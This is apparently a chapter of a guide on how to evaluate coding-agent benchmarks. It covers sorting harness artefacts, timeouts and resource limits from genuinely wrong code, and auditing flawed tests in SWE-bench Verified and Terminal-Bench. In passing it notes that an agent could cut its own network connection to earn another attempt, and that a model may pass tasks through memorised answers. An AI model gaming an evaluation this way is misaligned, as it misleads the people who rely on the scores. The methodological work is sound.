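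Once an evaluator has found such a task, a label makes it easy to find every affected submission. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) tags its tasks automatically, with labels that include "implicit naming" and "external dependency". Another label marks tasks where a patch fixes the issue but fails tests of unrelated code. The paper cautions that those failures are often valid, because the patch broke something.

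### Import errors that look like evidence

The same errors can make a harness too generous when the expected result is a failure. For example, the new tests should fail on the unmodified code, but they also count as failed if the project does not compile and none of them runs. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark covering several programming languages, reports that some projects do not compile at this point because the new tests use functions or variables that only the fix introduces.

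Agents that write their own tests can get credit when a scoring script counts an import failure as a detected bug. *SWE-Cycle* describes an agent whose test for the automation tool Ansible imported a function that exists only after the fix. The import failed on the old code before the test could check anything, and the test passed on the fixed code. The scoring script checked only for a failure followed by a pass, so it awarded full marks, although the test would have failed on any version without that function, whether or not the bug was present.

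Lu and colleagues use a similar check in their benchmark FrontierCode, which runs the agent's tests on the original code and requires them to fail. Such a check is more informative if it also requires the failure to come from an assertion, the line where a test compares actual and expected results.

### Tests that never ran and logs that were misread

The 23 failed reference solutions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found with their own scorer show how varied these faults are:

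| Fault in the scorer | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used pytest for Django and SymPy, which have their own test commands | 9 |
| Names that pytest generated for tests did not match the names SWE-bench had recorded | 7 |
| Passed an option that older versions of pytest reject | 3 |
| Could not read test results containing colour codes | 3 |
| Ran a test that needs the internet and hung without it | 1 |

The researchers warn against reading the 23 as a defect rate for SWE-bench. They fixed the colour problem by having pytest write its results to a structured file, and the name problem by first listing the tests pytest could find and then matching the names approximately. SWE-bench supplies the right test command and log parser for each project, and the researchers write that they should have imported those instead of writing their own.

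Even a good parser can't always recover the test results. *Multi-SWE-bench* mentions Java projects that run tests in parallel and write their output to the same log without marking which lines belong to which test. Some projects also put timestamps or random characters in test names, so the names change with every run. Then it is better to change how the tests report their results than to keep improving the parser.

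Correcting a parser can also lower scores. The improved parser in *UTBoost* exposed 64 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Lite, in addition to the wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier. Evaluators should therefore regrade passes as well as failures after correcting a parser.

### How much can cleaning the output recover?

In *HPC-Bench*, Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a rough answer by sorting compilation failures by cause. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder to speed up the most time-consuming part of existing scientific programs. In the first experiment, the code had to run on a single processor thread. The second allowed parallel code using OpenMP, a standard for dividing work among processor cores. The third used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips. Each model made ten attempts per program, on 92 programs in the first two experiments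 and 22 in the third.

The prompt required answers to contain only code, between fixed markers, and the harness inserted that code into the original program. An answer counted as malformed if the compiler received leftover markers or prose instead of source code.

| | Single thread | OpenMP | CUDA | Recoverable by post-processing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 2,760 | 2,760 | 660 | |
| Correct | 2,122 (76.9%) | 1,696 (61.4%) | 256 (38.8%) | |
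| Compilation failures | 249 | 574 | 232 | |
| Syntax errors | 212 (85.2%) | 462 (80.5%) | 124 (53.4%) | No |
| Type or declaration errors | 17 (6.8%) | 92 (16.0%) | 29 (12.5%) | Partly |
| Malformed output | 20 (8.0%) | 20 (3.5%) | 79 (34.1%) | Yes |

The percentages in the last three rows are shares of the compilation failures. Only malformed output counts as fully recoverable, and Cui and colleagues conclude that simple post-processing can fix only a limited subset of failures.

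In each of the first two experiments, the pass rate would have risen by only 0.7 percentage points if all 20 malformed answers had been correct. In the CUDA experiment, the same assumption would raise the pass rate from 38.8% to 50.8%. A more realistic guess is that the cleaned answers would succeed as often as the answers that compiled, about 60% of the time, which would give a pass rate of about 46%. Even this may be too high, because replies containing only prose have no code to recover.

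The breakdown combines the three models, so it doesn't show whether one of them produced most of the 79 malformed answers, which would matter for a ranking. Rabbi and colleagues found that prose or formatting contaminated fewer than 1% of answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder but about 5% from Magicoder.

### Which repairs are fair

A repair is fair if it gives the submission the conditions the task specified, leaves the submitted code unchanged, and applies to every model. These criteria make most common repairs easy to classify.

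| Repair | Fair? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code fences, markers and surrounding prose | Yes | The program stays the same |
| Install a library that the task promised | Yes | Every submission should have had it |
| Install whatever library the code asks for | Sometimes | The task must allow outside libraries |
| Add a linker flag or set the language version | Sometimes | The task must allow that library or version |
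| Restore missing test data | Yes | The data belongs to the tests |
| Correct the test command or the log parser | Yes | Neither is part of the answer |
| Let a test accept a different function name | Sometimes | The task must leave the name open |
| Add a bracket, header, import or declaration | No | This rewrites the answer |

Removing prose can still go wrong if a reply contains several code blocks, so the harness needs a fixed rule, such as always taking the last block. If it tries each block until one passes, a model that writes several versions gets several attempts. There is also a case for leaving the prose in when another program will use the replies directly, because stray prose is then a real defect. An evaluator who isn't sure how people will use the score can publish it both with and without the clean-up.

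When a Python program fails because a package is missing, the *DevBench* harness tries to install the package and runs the program again. For JavaScript and TypeScript, it retries up to five times. This is reasonable if the task lets the model choose its own packages, but if the task specifies a fixed environment, it gives the model help that isn't part of the task.

Leftover compiled files are a less obvious cause of failure. *Multi-SWE-bench* notes that agents working in C and C++ sometimes leave them behind, and these files can prevent the patch from applying. Removing them seems fair because it leaves the source code untouched, and the build recreates them from that code.

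Programs that run but never execute their main logic are harder to classify. Rabbi and colleagues found translations that had the right logic in a function but no code to call it, so the program printed nothing. Such a translation is incomplete if the task asked for a complete program. A simple script can find these cases and add the missing call, but that changes the submitted code, so under the researchers' rule the failure is not an artefact, and they report it separately.

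### Adaptive grading

It is easy to adjust a test by hand for one renamed function, but an evaluation may contain thousands of submissions with different names. Lu and colleagues automate the work with an approach they call adaptive classical grading. Their tool, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the names and similar details in a submission. The adapted tests then run as usual, so the verdict still comes from running the code, which is an advantage over a judge that only reads it.

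On the pylint task, such a tool could replace get_annotation with the submission's own name for the same function. On the Vuls task, the submission might have no equivalent function. The tool would then have to either write the helper itself, which supplies part of the answer, or drop the tests that need it, which leaves less of the submission tested.

The main risk is that the language model removes a real error along with the mismatch, for example by relaxing an expected value or adding a missing step to the application code. If only failed submissions go through the tool, its mistakes can only raise the pass rate, so evaluators need to measure how often it lets wrong code pass. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues have each task's author write a deliberately wrong solution and try to get it past the grader, as well as a valid alternative that should pass. They publish no separate error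 rate for mutagent.

*SWE-Cycle* offers some evidence from a related task. Its judge, a model that can also rewrite inadequate tests, agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of 113 code submissions. The judge is normally given the reference solution. When the researchers withheld it, average code scores on their end-to-end tasks rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Nearly all of the inflation came from the judge's reading of the code, and the scores based on running the code barely changed. A model that adapts tests should therefore be given the reference solution, and the result should depend on execution as far as possible.

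In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases from a specification, Claude Opus 5 judged whether the task or the model caused each failure in 744 attempts by four models, including itself. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes, but the other 13 also contained failures it attributed to the model. The paper warns that the judge may miss a requirement spread across a long specification and so excuse a genuine error. Even if the judge was wrong every time it faulted the task, ignoring those failures would have raised the combined pass rate by only about 2 points.

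Models can also introduce errors into tests when rewriting them. Rabbi and colleagues used a model to convert Python tests to Java and found errors in about 5–10% of 164 cases, some of which made correct programs fail. When the prompt stated the required data types, the error rate fell below 1%.

An evaluator who uses adaptive grading can limit the risk by allowing changes only to names and import lines and keeping every expected value unchanged. The adapted tests should still fail on the unmodified code and on known wrong solutions, for reasons other than a missing name. The evaluator should also save each edit so that a reviewer can check a sample.

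### Compile errors in the submission

Some compile errors will remain after all fair repairs. If the harness extracted the code correctly and used the promised compiler and libraries, and the error is in a line the model wrote, the submission has failed.

Code that doesn't build fails a task that asks for working code, though this can seem harsh when the mistake is tiny. The Go compiler, for example, rejects unused variables and imports, and Rabbi and colleagues found that models often leave them behind when translating from more permissive languages. A programmer could delete the offending line in seconds, but anyone who does so before grading is measuring what the model and the corrector can do together.

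Near misses can still be of interest, especially when a programmer will be available to fix the model's code. The evaluator can fix the small errors in a copy of the code, run the tests and separately report the share that then passes. A genuine compile error still counts as a failure in the original pass rate.

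## Separating timeouts and resource limits from wrong code

Code that builds and starts can still fail because it is stopped before it finishes. The log then shows a timeout or a killed process. The evaluator can tell from this that the run hit a limit, but not whether a correct solution could have stayed within it.

### Three clocks and a memory limit

Evaluations of coding agents usually have one time limit for the agent's work and another for the tests. In *SpecPath* (2026), for example, the agent has 20 minutes and each test command has two. Some tasks add a third limit by requiring the submitted program to run within a certain time. The container also has a memory limit, and the system kills a process when the container goes over it.

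| Limit | Applies to | Typical sign | Is the failure an artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's working time | Everything the agent does before grading | A transcript that stops in the middle of the work | Depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure |
| Test time | The grading run | A finished submission and a test log that breaks off | Usually, unless the submitted code hangs or is needlessly slow |
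| Required running time | The submitted program | A measured time above the stated maximum | No, if the machine is as fast as the task assumes |
| Memory | Every process in the container | Exit code 137 or "OOMKilled" | Depends on what the task promised and what else was running |

Exit code 137 means that something forcibly killed the process. The usual reason is a lack of memory, but container software also kills processes this way when a run times out, so it is worth checking the system log.

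A timeout is a harness artefact when the limit is incidental, such as a cap set to stop a stuck test from blocking the queue, but a true failure when speed is part of the task. *AgentSLABench* (2026), for example, specifies CPU, memory and time budgets for each task, so an agent that exceeds them has failed by the benchmark's definition.

The agent's working time is the hardest case. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted an apparent top score to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but it had set the limit to 30 minutes for every task, when most allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why the maintainers removed the score: "Timeouts affect task difficulty." OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again. Anyone comparing a score with a leaderboard has to use the leaderboard's limits and count timeouts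 the same way. But someone who only wants to know whether a model can do the work may reasonably treat the five-minute limit as incidental.

*Benchmarks as Software* reports that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of 2.0, ended in an agent timeout. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Extending the time limits to as much as 32 times the original removed most of the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The scaffolds differed mainly in speed, but you can't tell that from the scores at the standard limit.

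A timed-out agent may also have finished the important part of its work. The same evaluation graded what the agent had produced when time ran out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. A harness that fails every timed-out run would have rejected them.

### Checking whether the limit caused the failure

Test timeouts are the easiest to investigate because the submission is already saved and only needs regrading. The evaluator can first regrade it on an idle machine with the original limit. If it passes, other jobs probably slowed the first run. If it times out again, the evaluator can try twice the limit and then five times.

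A submission that passes at twice the limit was probably a little too slow for a tight limit. One that needs five times the limit may be inefficient, and whether that matters depends on the task. If a submission still hangs, its code may contain an endless loop, but the harness can also be at fault. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe four tasks they had converted to a common format from GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated everyday situations. The converted version never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did and however long it ran.

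Timing the reference solution on the same machine shows how much room the limit leaves. If the reference needs 80 seconds of a 100-second limit, a correct solution that is slightly slower will fail. *Benchmarks as Software* generally raised tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. That is a sensible minimum for the tests' time limit, but it is less informative about the agent's time limit, because running a known solution takes far less time than finding one.

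When speed is part of the task, evaluators need to protect the timings from interference. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asks agents to speed up software services that the researchers deliberately slowed down. Before any agent ran, the researchers timed the slowed version and the reference three times each and recorded the averages. They measured on a dedicated host with no other load and used the same recorded times for all 1,755 trials. This keeps the trials comparable as long as the machine's speed doesn't change, which an evaluator can check by timing the reference again at intervals.

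Agent timeouts take more work to investigate. Giving the agent more time means running it again, and the second attempt may pass by luck, so the evaluator needs several attempts per task at each limit. Harbor, the software that runs recent versions of Terminal-Bench, makes the limits fairly easy to change, with one setting that multiplies all of them and separate multipliers for individual phases.

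A method that uses less compute is to run each agent once with a very long limit, record when it finishes, and calculate how many successful runs would have finished within shorter limits. This misses cases where an agent's work would have passed at the shorter limit even though the agent hadn't finished. It also assumes that agents behave the same way under every limit, which is doubtful if they know the limit, as they do in Terminal-Bench 3.0.

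The evaluator should sort the failures by task, host and hour. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out under both scaffolds it compared and at every level of reasoning effort. That pattern suggests that the tests or the machine caused the timeouts. The paper's scores include all five tasks. This doesn't affect the difference between the scaffolds, but it lowers both pass rates if the tasks are otherwise solvable.

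Failures that cluster on one host suggest a faulty or overloaded machine, and failures that cluster in time may come from a slow model service. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's response times vary with traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. An auditor can sort failures by host only if the evaluation recorded it. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) documented separate time limits for building the environment, running the agent and running the tests, but did not record the host hardware or the cloud region.

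Some faults of this kind appear only under load. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes running reference solutions and their tests in parallel and back to back. This exposed failures that a single clean run does not show.

### Why containers run out of memory

Coding agents use memory in short bursts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured changes of up to 2.9 GB within one second and found that 98.5% of the bursts happened during tool calls, such as running tests or installing packages. An agent can therefore briefly exceed its memory limit even if its average use is far below it.

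The effect of briefly exceeding a memory limit depends on how the system enforces it. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the point at which it kills the container. If both have the same value, there is no room for even a brief excess. *AOS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, told agents that they had 8 GB of memory and recorded that figure as the limit but did not enforce it, and some runs used more. Two evaluations can therefore report the same memory limit but treat the same run differently.

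Harbor's *Managing Resources* describes separate policies for requesting an amount of a resource, limiting a job to that amount, and guaranteeing it. A guarantee requires the cloud provider to support both requests and limits. Harbor does not start a job if the provider cannot enforce the chosen policy, which is safer than silently ignoring the setting.

The number of processor cores can also affect whether a task passes. On a Terminal-Bench task that builds the machine-learning library Caffe, parallel builds ran out of memory until the company Z.ai limited how many cores the container could see. A build that starts one process per core needs more memory on a machine with more cores, so a task that works on a laptop can fail on a server.

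It also matters whether the container exceeded its own memory limit or the whole machine ran out of memory. A container that exceeds a stated and properly enforced limit has arguably failed the task. If other jobs used up the machine's memory, the failure is an artefact. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, the status "Evicted" often means the machine ran short of resources.

### Anthropic's experiment

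The 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 mentioned earlier comes from an experiment Anthropic published in February 2026. Its engineers ran the benchmark on Kubernetes and noticed that their results didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how each system enforced resource limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists a recommended amount of CPU and memory for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and killed any container that went over it, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

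To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic gives figures for three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
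| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The 2 points are the total rise of 6 minus the rise of almost 4 that Anthropic reports from 3x to uncapped. With a p-value of 0.40, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time.

Extra resources mainly prevent crashes up to about three times the recommended amount, after which their effect changes. Over that range, infrastructure errors fall from 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001), but the success rate hardly changes. According to Anthropic, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring when it hit the memory limit and was never close to a correct solution.

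The success rates alone don't prove this. Between 1x and 3x, 3.7% of runs stopped crashing. If roughly half of them had succeeded, we would expect a rise of about 2 points. A rise of zero would also fit the data. Anthropic says it saw the pattern in its data, which is better evidence, but it doesn't say how many crashed runs it examined.

Above 3x, infrastructure errors drop by another 1.6 points while the success rate rises by almost 4. Even if every one of those rescued runs had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase must have come from somewhere else. According to Anthropic, the extra resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites, which makes the benchmark easier.

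One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and need much less memory. Neither approach is wrong, but the memory limit affects which agent looks better.

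Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, although the size varied. It hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. It also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so the effect should be smaller.

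### Infrastructure errors are not lost points

An infrastructure-error rate of 5.8% doesn't necessarily mean the score is 5.8 points too low. From one end of Anthropic's experiment to the other, errors fell by 5.3 points and success rose by 6, but the similarity between these figures is largely a coincidence. Most of the improvement came after the 3x setting, when most of the errors had already disappeared.

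An infrastructure error is a false rejection only if the run would otherwise have produced a correct solution. Counting every such error as a pass therefore overstates the pass rate. Repeating the affected tasks with enough extra resources to prevent crashes, but not enough to make the tasks easier, shows how many points the errors lowered the pass rate by.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount and the kill threshold for each task, and choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. But a small experiment has so much noise that almost any threshold would pass, so an evaluator who follows this rule should also report how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

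Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match.

### Calibration in Terminal-Bench 4.0

Eight tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were found to have too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The problem recurred in version 3.0, released in July 2026 with 74 harder tasks. According to Snorkel AI, agents were failing some of these tasks because the budget was too small for the work, and reviewers saw this only when they looked at agents' behaviour across the whole set.

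For version 4.0, released in August, the maintainers calibrated time, CPU and memory with Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with far more resources than they should need and then choose a reasonable setting that does not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic article, ran the experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour agent time limit, and the Terminal-Bench maintainers report that frontier models rarely or never reach it.

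This makes it much less likely that a slow connection or a busy machine will turn a success into a failure. But with an eight-hour limit, speed hardly affects the result, so anyone who cares about speed or cost needs to look at those figures separately.

The release notes give no pass rates for the settings the team compared, so the effect of the calibration alone is unknown. For example, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% to 44.5% between the two versions, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. However, version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, and these totals don't separate the effects of the changes.

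Most of the remaining errors are refusals, where the model declines the task, and responses that exceed the maximum output length. Neither has much to do with the machine. A refusal is the model's behaviour and normally counts as a failure, although two of the eight removed tasks were dropped because of refusals. Exceeding the output limit is more like a timeout, because the evaluator may be able to raise the limit.

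Sonnet 5 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of limits from wrong code. It sometimes hit the eight-hour limit or the output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens (word fragments that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Terminal-Bench notes that it had not enabled a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. But heavy token use doesn't rule out a high score, since Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard lists the later Sonnet 5.5 as using 19.4 billion tokens and solving 61.8% of the tasks. Rerunning Sonnet 5 with the longer output setting would show how much of its low score comes from the configuration.

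Terminal-Bench now treats any change to the agent's resources as a new major version, which requires rerunning every model. This is the right policy because regrading saved work cannot show what an agent would have done with more time or memory.

### Scoring interrupted runs

Even a well-calibrated evaluation will have some interrupted runs. The evaluator can count them as failures, exclude them or run them again. To compare these choices, suppose that of 500 planned runs, 300 pass, 170 finish and fail, and 30 are interrupted.

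| Treatment | Calculation | Pass rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 300/500 | 60.0% | Too low if some interrupted runs would have passed |
| Exclude | 300/470 | 63.8% | Too high if interrupted runs were less likely to pass than the others |
| Rerun, and 9 of the 30 pass | 309/500 | 61.8% | Too high if the agent's own behaviour causes interruptions |

Without interruptions, the pass rate would have been between 60% and 66%, depending on how many of the 30 interrupted runs would have passed. Publishing that range takes one line and shows readers how much the choice of how to count those runs could affect the result.

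Counting interruptions as failures penalises a model for faults it didn't cause. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that its first run recorded 30 episodes as failures although connection errors with the model service had ended them. If one company's service is less reliable than another's, this policy also distorts the ranking.

Evaluators who exclude interrupted runs assume that those runs would have passed as often as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this is often wrong, since most of the runs that crashed seem to have been failing already. Evaluators who exclude runs should at least publish the coverage, which *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines as the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In that paper's additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 runs (99.47%) received a score, so excluding the rest can hardly have affected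 the results.

Rerunning is the fairest option when the interruption had nothing to do with the agent. When the agent caused it, rerunning raises the agent's score by giving it another chance after one kind of failure. Suppose an agent solves a task in 50% of attempts, gives a wrong answer in 30% and runs out of time or memory in 20%. If interruptions count as failures, its expected score is 50%. If the evaluator repeats the task until an attempt finishes, its expected score is 50/80, or 62.5%, the same as excluding interrupted attempts would give on that task.

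Some benchmarks replace runs that time out. *EverydayBench* (2026) discards attempts that end in a timeout or an execution failure and retries until one finishes cleanly. *SkillsBench* uses timed-out runs only when no healthy replacement is available. Their scores therefore reflect how well an agent does when it finishes more than how often it finishes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found the same problem hidden in its software, which repeated a whole run up to five times after any error and kept the last result. The study changed the number of attempts to one.

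It is better to handle an interrupted run according to the cause of the interruption, and *SWE-Residual* (2026) has clear rules for this. An agent that uses up its budget has failed. If the network, model service or container breaks down, the run restarts from the same initial state. If only the grading breaks down, the harness regrades the saved work where possible, so the agent does not get a new attempt.

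*InfraBench* (2026), where agents configure networks and servers, has to be stricter because an agent can damage its own environment. It repeats runs that break down before the agent starts work. After that point every attempt counts, so an agent cannot earn another try by cutting off its own network connection. However, a fault on the evaluator's side may also count against the agent.

These policies matter more when interruptions are common. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making applications faster, needed 768 scored runs for its eight main agents. Another 349 runs produced no usable score, mostly because of failures in the model service or cancelled infrastructure. It reran those runs but counted timeouts and memory kills as the agent's failures. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out infrastructure errors, which affected about 27% of its trials, before analysing the causes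 of failure.

As with regrading, the evaluator's rule has to apply to passes as well as failures. The robot study counts every episode with a connection error in its vision service as inconclusive, whatever the outcome. *Async-RBench* (2026) likewise allows one valid score per planned run and never picks the best of several.

The evaluator should set these rules before seeing any scores and record the reason for each rerun. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) stores the number of attempts behind every result and reports scores both with and without infrastructure reruns. If the two scores differ widely, the pass rate depends heavily on how the evaluator classified the interruptions, and a sample of those logs should be rechecked.

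## Finding tests that reject correct solutions

After an evaluator has dealt with build faults, damaged answers and resource limits, the remaining failures are those where the code built, the tests ran to the end and at least one test failed. Usually the code is wrong, but a correct solution can also fail if the tests require something the task didn't ask for. The log looks the same in both cases, so someone has to compare the tests with the task to tell them apart.

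### Four kinds of mismatch

An overly strict test accepts only one of several correct solutions. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, describe an Astropy task that requires an exception naming the missing required columns. The test compares the message with a fixed string that includes "expected ['time', 'a'] as the first columns but found ['time', 'b']". A patch with the message "required column 'a' is missing" meets this requirement but fails the test. The pylint and Vuls tasks described earlier have the same flaw, although their failures appear as import and compile errors.

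Some tests require behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. The SymPy task sympy-18199 involves three issues, but the model is given only one. It concerns nthroot_mod, a function that looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *p* divides *a* exactly, *x* = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function omits it. According to the pull request's release note, the function now also supports composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime), which the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI reports that models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

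A misleading prompt leads the model to behaviour that the tests reject. The coding-tool company Verdent describes a task whose instructions specify one leading space when converting text to Markdown, while the hidden test requires two.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Flipt, the feature-switching server mentioned earlier, has an operator called "is not one of", which should be true when a value is absent from a list. Its developers first made it behave exactly like "is one of" and corrected it later. SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from the earlier version. One of them checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false". A correct implementation returns "true" and fails, while one that repeats the original bug passes.

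A test can fairly check a requirement that the prompt leaves out if programmers could reasonably infer it, for example from the surrounding code. If every function in a module raises the same type of error for bad input, it is reasonable to test that a new function does too. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI counts a missing requirement as a flaw only if the tests enforce it and nobody could reasonably have inferred it.

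That leaves room for disagreement about what is reasonable. Wang and colleagues use a rule that depends less on the reviewer's judgement. They count an issue as incomplete if a maintainer had to ask the reporter for more information or if the requirements changed during the discussion. This rule probably misses some incomplete issues, because an experienced maintainer may understand an issue that other people would find unclear.

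OpenAI's two audits use different terms for the same problem, which can make them hard to compare. In February 2026, OpenAI called overly strict tests "narrow" and tests for unstated behaviour "wide". In its later audit, it calls the mismatch between unstated behaviour and the tests that check for it "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the prompt.

### Checking a task

It makes sense to start with tasks that strong models repeatedly fail. Wang and colleagues counted how many of 131 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved each task. No system had solved 34 of the tasks, and the researchers found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 14 of those (41.2%), compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. A reviewer who starts with the unsolved tasks will therefore find flaws much faster. But the researchers found no mismatch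 in the other 20 unsolved tasks, so a task that no system solves may simply be difficult.

The reviewer should read the prompt and write down its requirements before reading the reference solution, because the solution's choices tend to look obvious once seen. Next, the reviewer goes through the failing tests line by line and checks whether the prompt or the existing code supports each requirement. The reference solution and the pull request usually explain where the unsupported requirements came from.

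| Task | What the tests require | What the prompt supports | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Include zero when *p* divides *a* | The same, with an example | Fair |
| SymPy | Handle values of *p* that are not prime | Nothing | Unstated behaviour |
| Astropy | Raise an exception when a column is missing | The same | Fair |
| Astropy | Use one exact message | Any message that identifies the missing columns | Overly strict |
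| Flipt | "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is false | The statement is true | Wrong test |

A flaw that seems clear from reading a test should still be checked by running it, because the test may accept more solutions than it appears to. The reference solution will usually pass even if the test is flawed, so the reviewer can write a different valid solution and run the tests on that. For the SymPy task, this could be a patch that only adds the missing zero. The reviewer should first confirm that the patch works without relying on the disputed tests, for instance by running the issue's example, nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17), and checking that the answer includes zero.

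If the reviewer's alternative solution fails only on requirements that the prompt doesn't support, the tests are at fault. If it passes everything, the suspected flaw may not exist, or this solution may happen to avoid it. If it fails on a requirement that the prompt does support, the solution probably has a bug.

A submission can be wrong even if the test it failed is proven to be flawed. A model's patch for the SymPy task, for example, might fail the tests for composite moduli and also leave out the zero. The reviewer therefore has to correct or remove the disputed tests and grade the saved submissions again. Those that then pass may have been wrongly rejected, but a person still has to confirm that they do what the task requires.

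An audit that starts from failures also misses flawed tasks that models pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a comment that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which suggests that the real change was in its training data. An overly strict test can therefore favour models trained on the answer over those that produce a good solution without it.

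To estimate how many flawed tasks a benchmark contains, an evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the tasks that models pass. Suppose models pass 400 tasks, and a reviewer finds 3 flawed ones in a random sample of 60. That suggests about 20 of the 400 are flawed, and a search through only the failures would miss all of them.

### SWE-bench Verified: 59% of which tasks?

OpenAI's February audit reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of those 138. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. These tasks were more likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

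At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If any of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. This should remove most false alarms, although a flaw that every engineer missed was not rechecked. The article gives only percentages for each type of flaw, but the number of tasks is easy to calculate.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 reviewed | Tasks (calculated) | Share of all 500 |
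|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests for unstated behaviour | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. But the flaws most likely to cause false rejections should be rarer among those, since o3 solved them consistently.

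The 59.4% is also a share of tasks, not of correct solutions. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2's 31 successes suggest that many of these tasks can be passed, for whatever reason, so 83.6% is not a firm ceiling.

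Wang and colleagues avoided the selection problem by examining all 500 tasks, and they found mismatches in 68 (13.6%). This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 16.4% because the reviewers used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests and the description were fair to the model, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the pull request matched the issue. Some of the mismatch categories have little to do with rejecting correct work.

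| Mismatch found by Wang and colleagues | Tasks | Likely effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| The human fix was incomplete or introduced a bug | 30 | Tests may enforce a bug or check only part of the fix |
| The pull request did more than the issue asked | 22 | Tests may require unstated behaviour |
| Later discussion completed or changed the issue | 18 | The model may lack information it needs |
| An earlier pull request had already done part of the work | 3 | The task may be easier than it looks |
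| Tests require exact text or values missing from the issue | 1 | Correct work with different wording fails |

The counts in the table add up to more than 68 because some tasks belong to several categories. The categories most likely to cause false rejections (the second, third and last rows) cover at most 41 tasks, about half as many as the 75 with strict or unstated requirements in OpenAI's audit.

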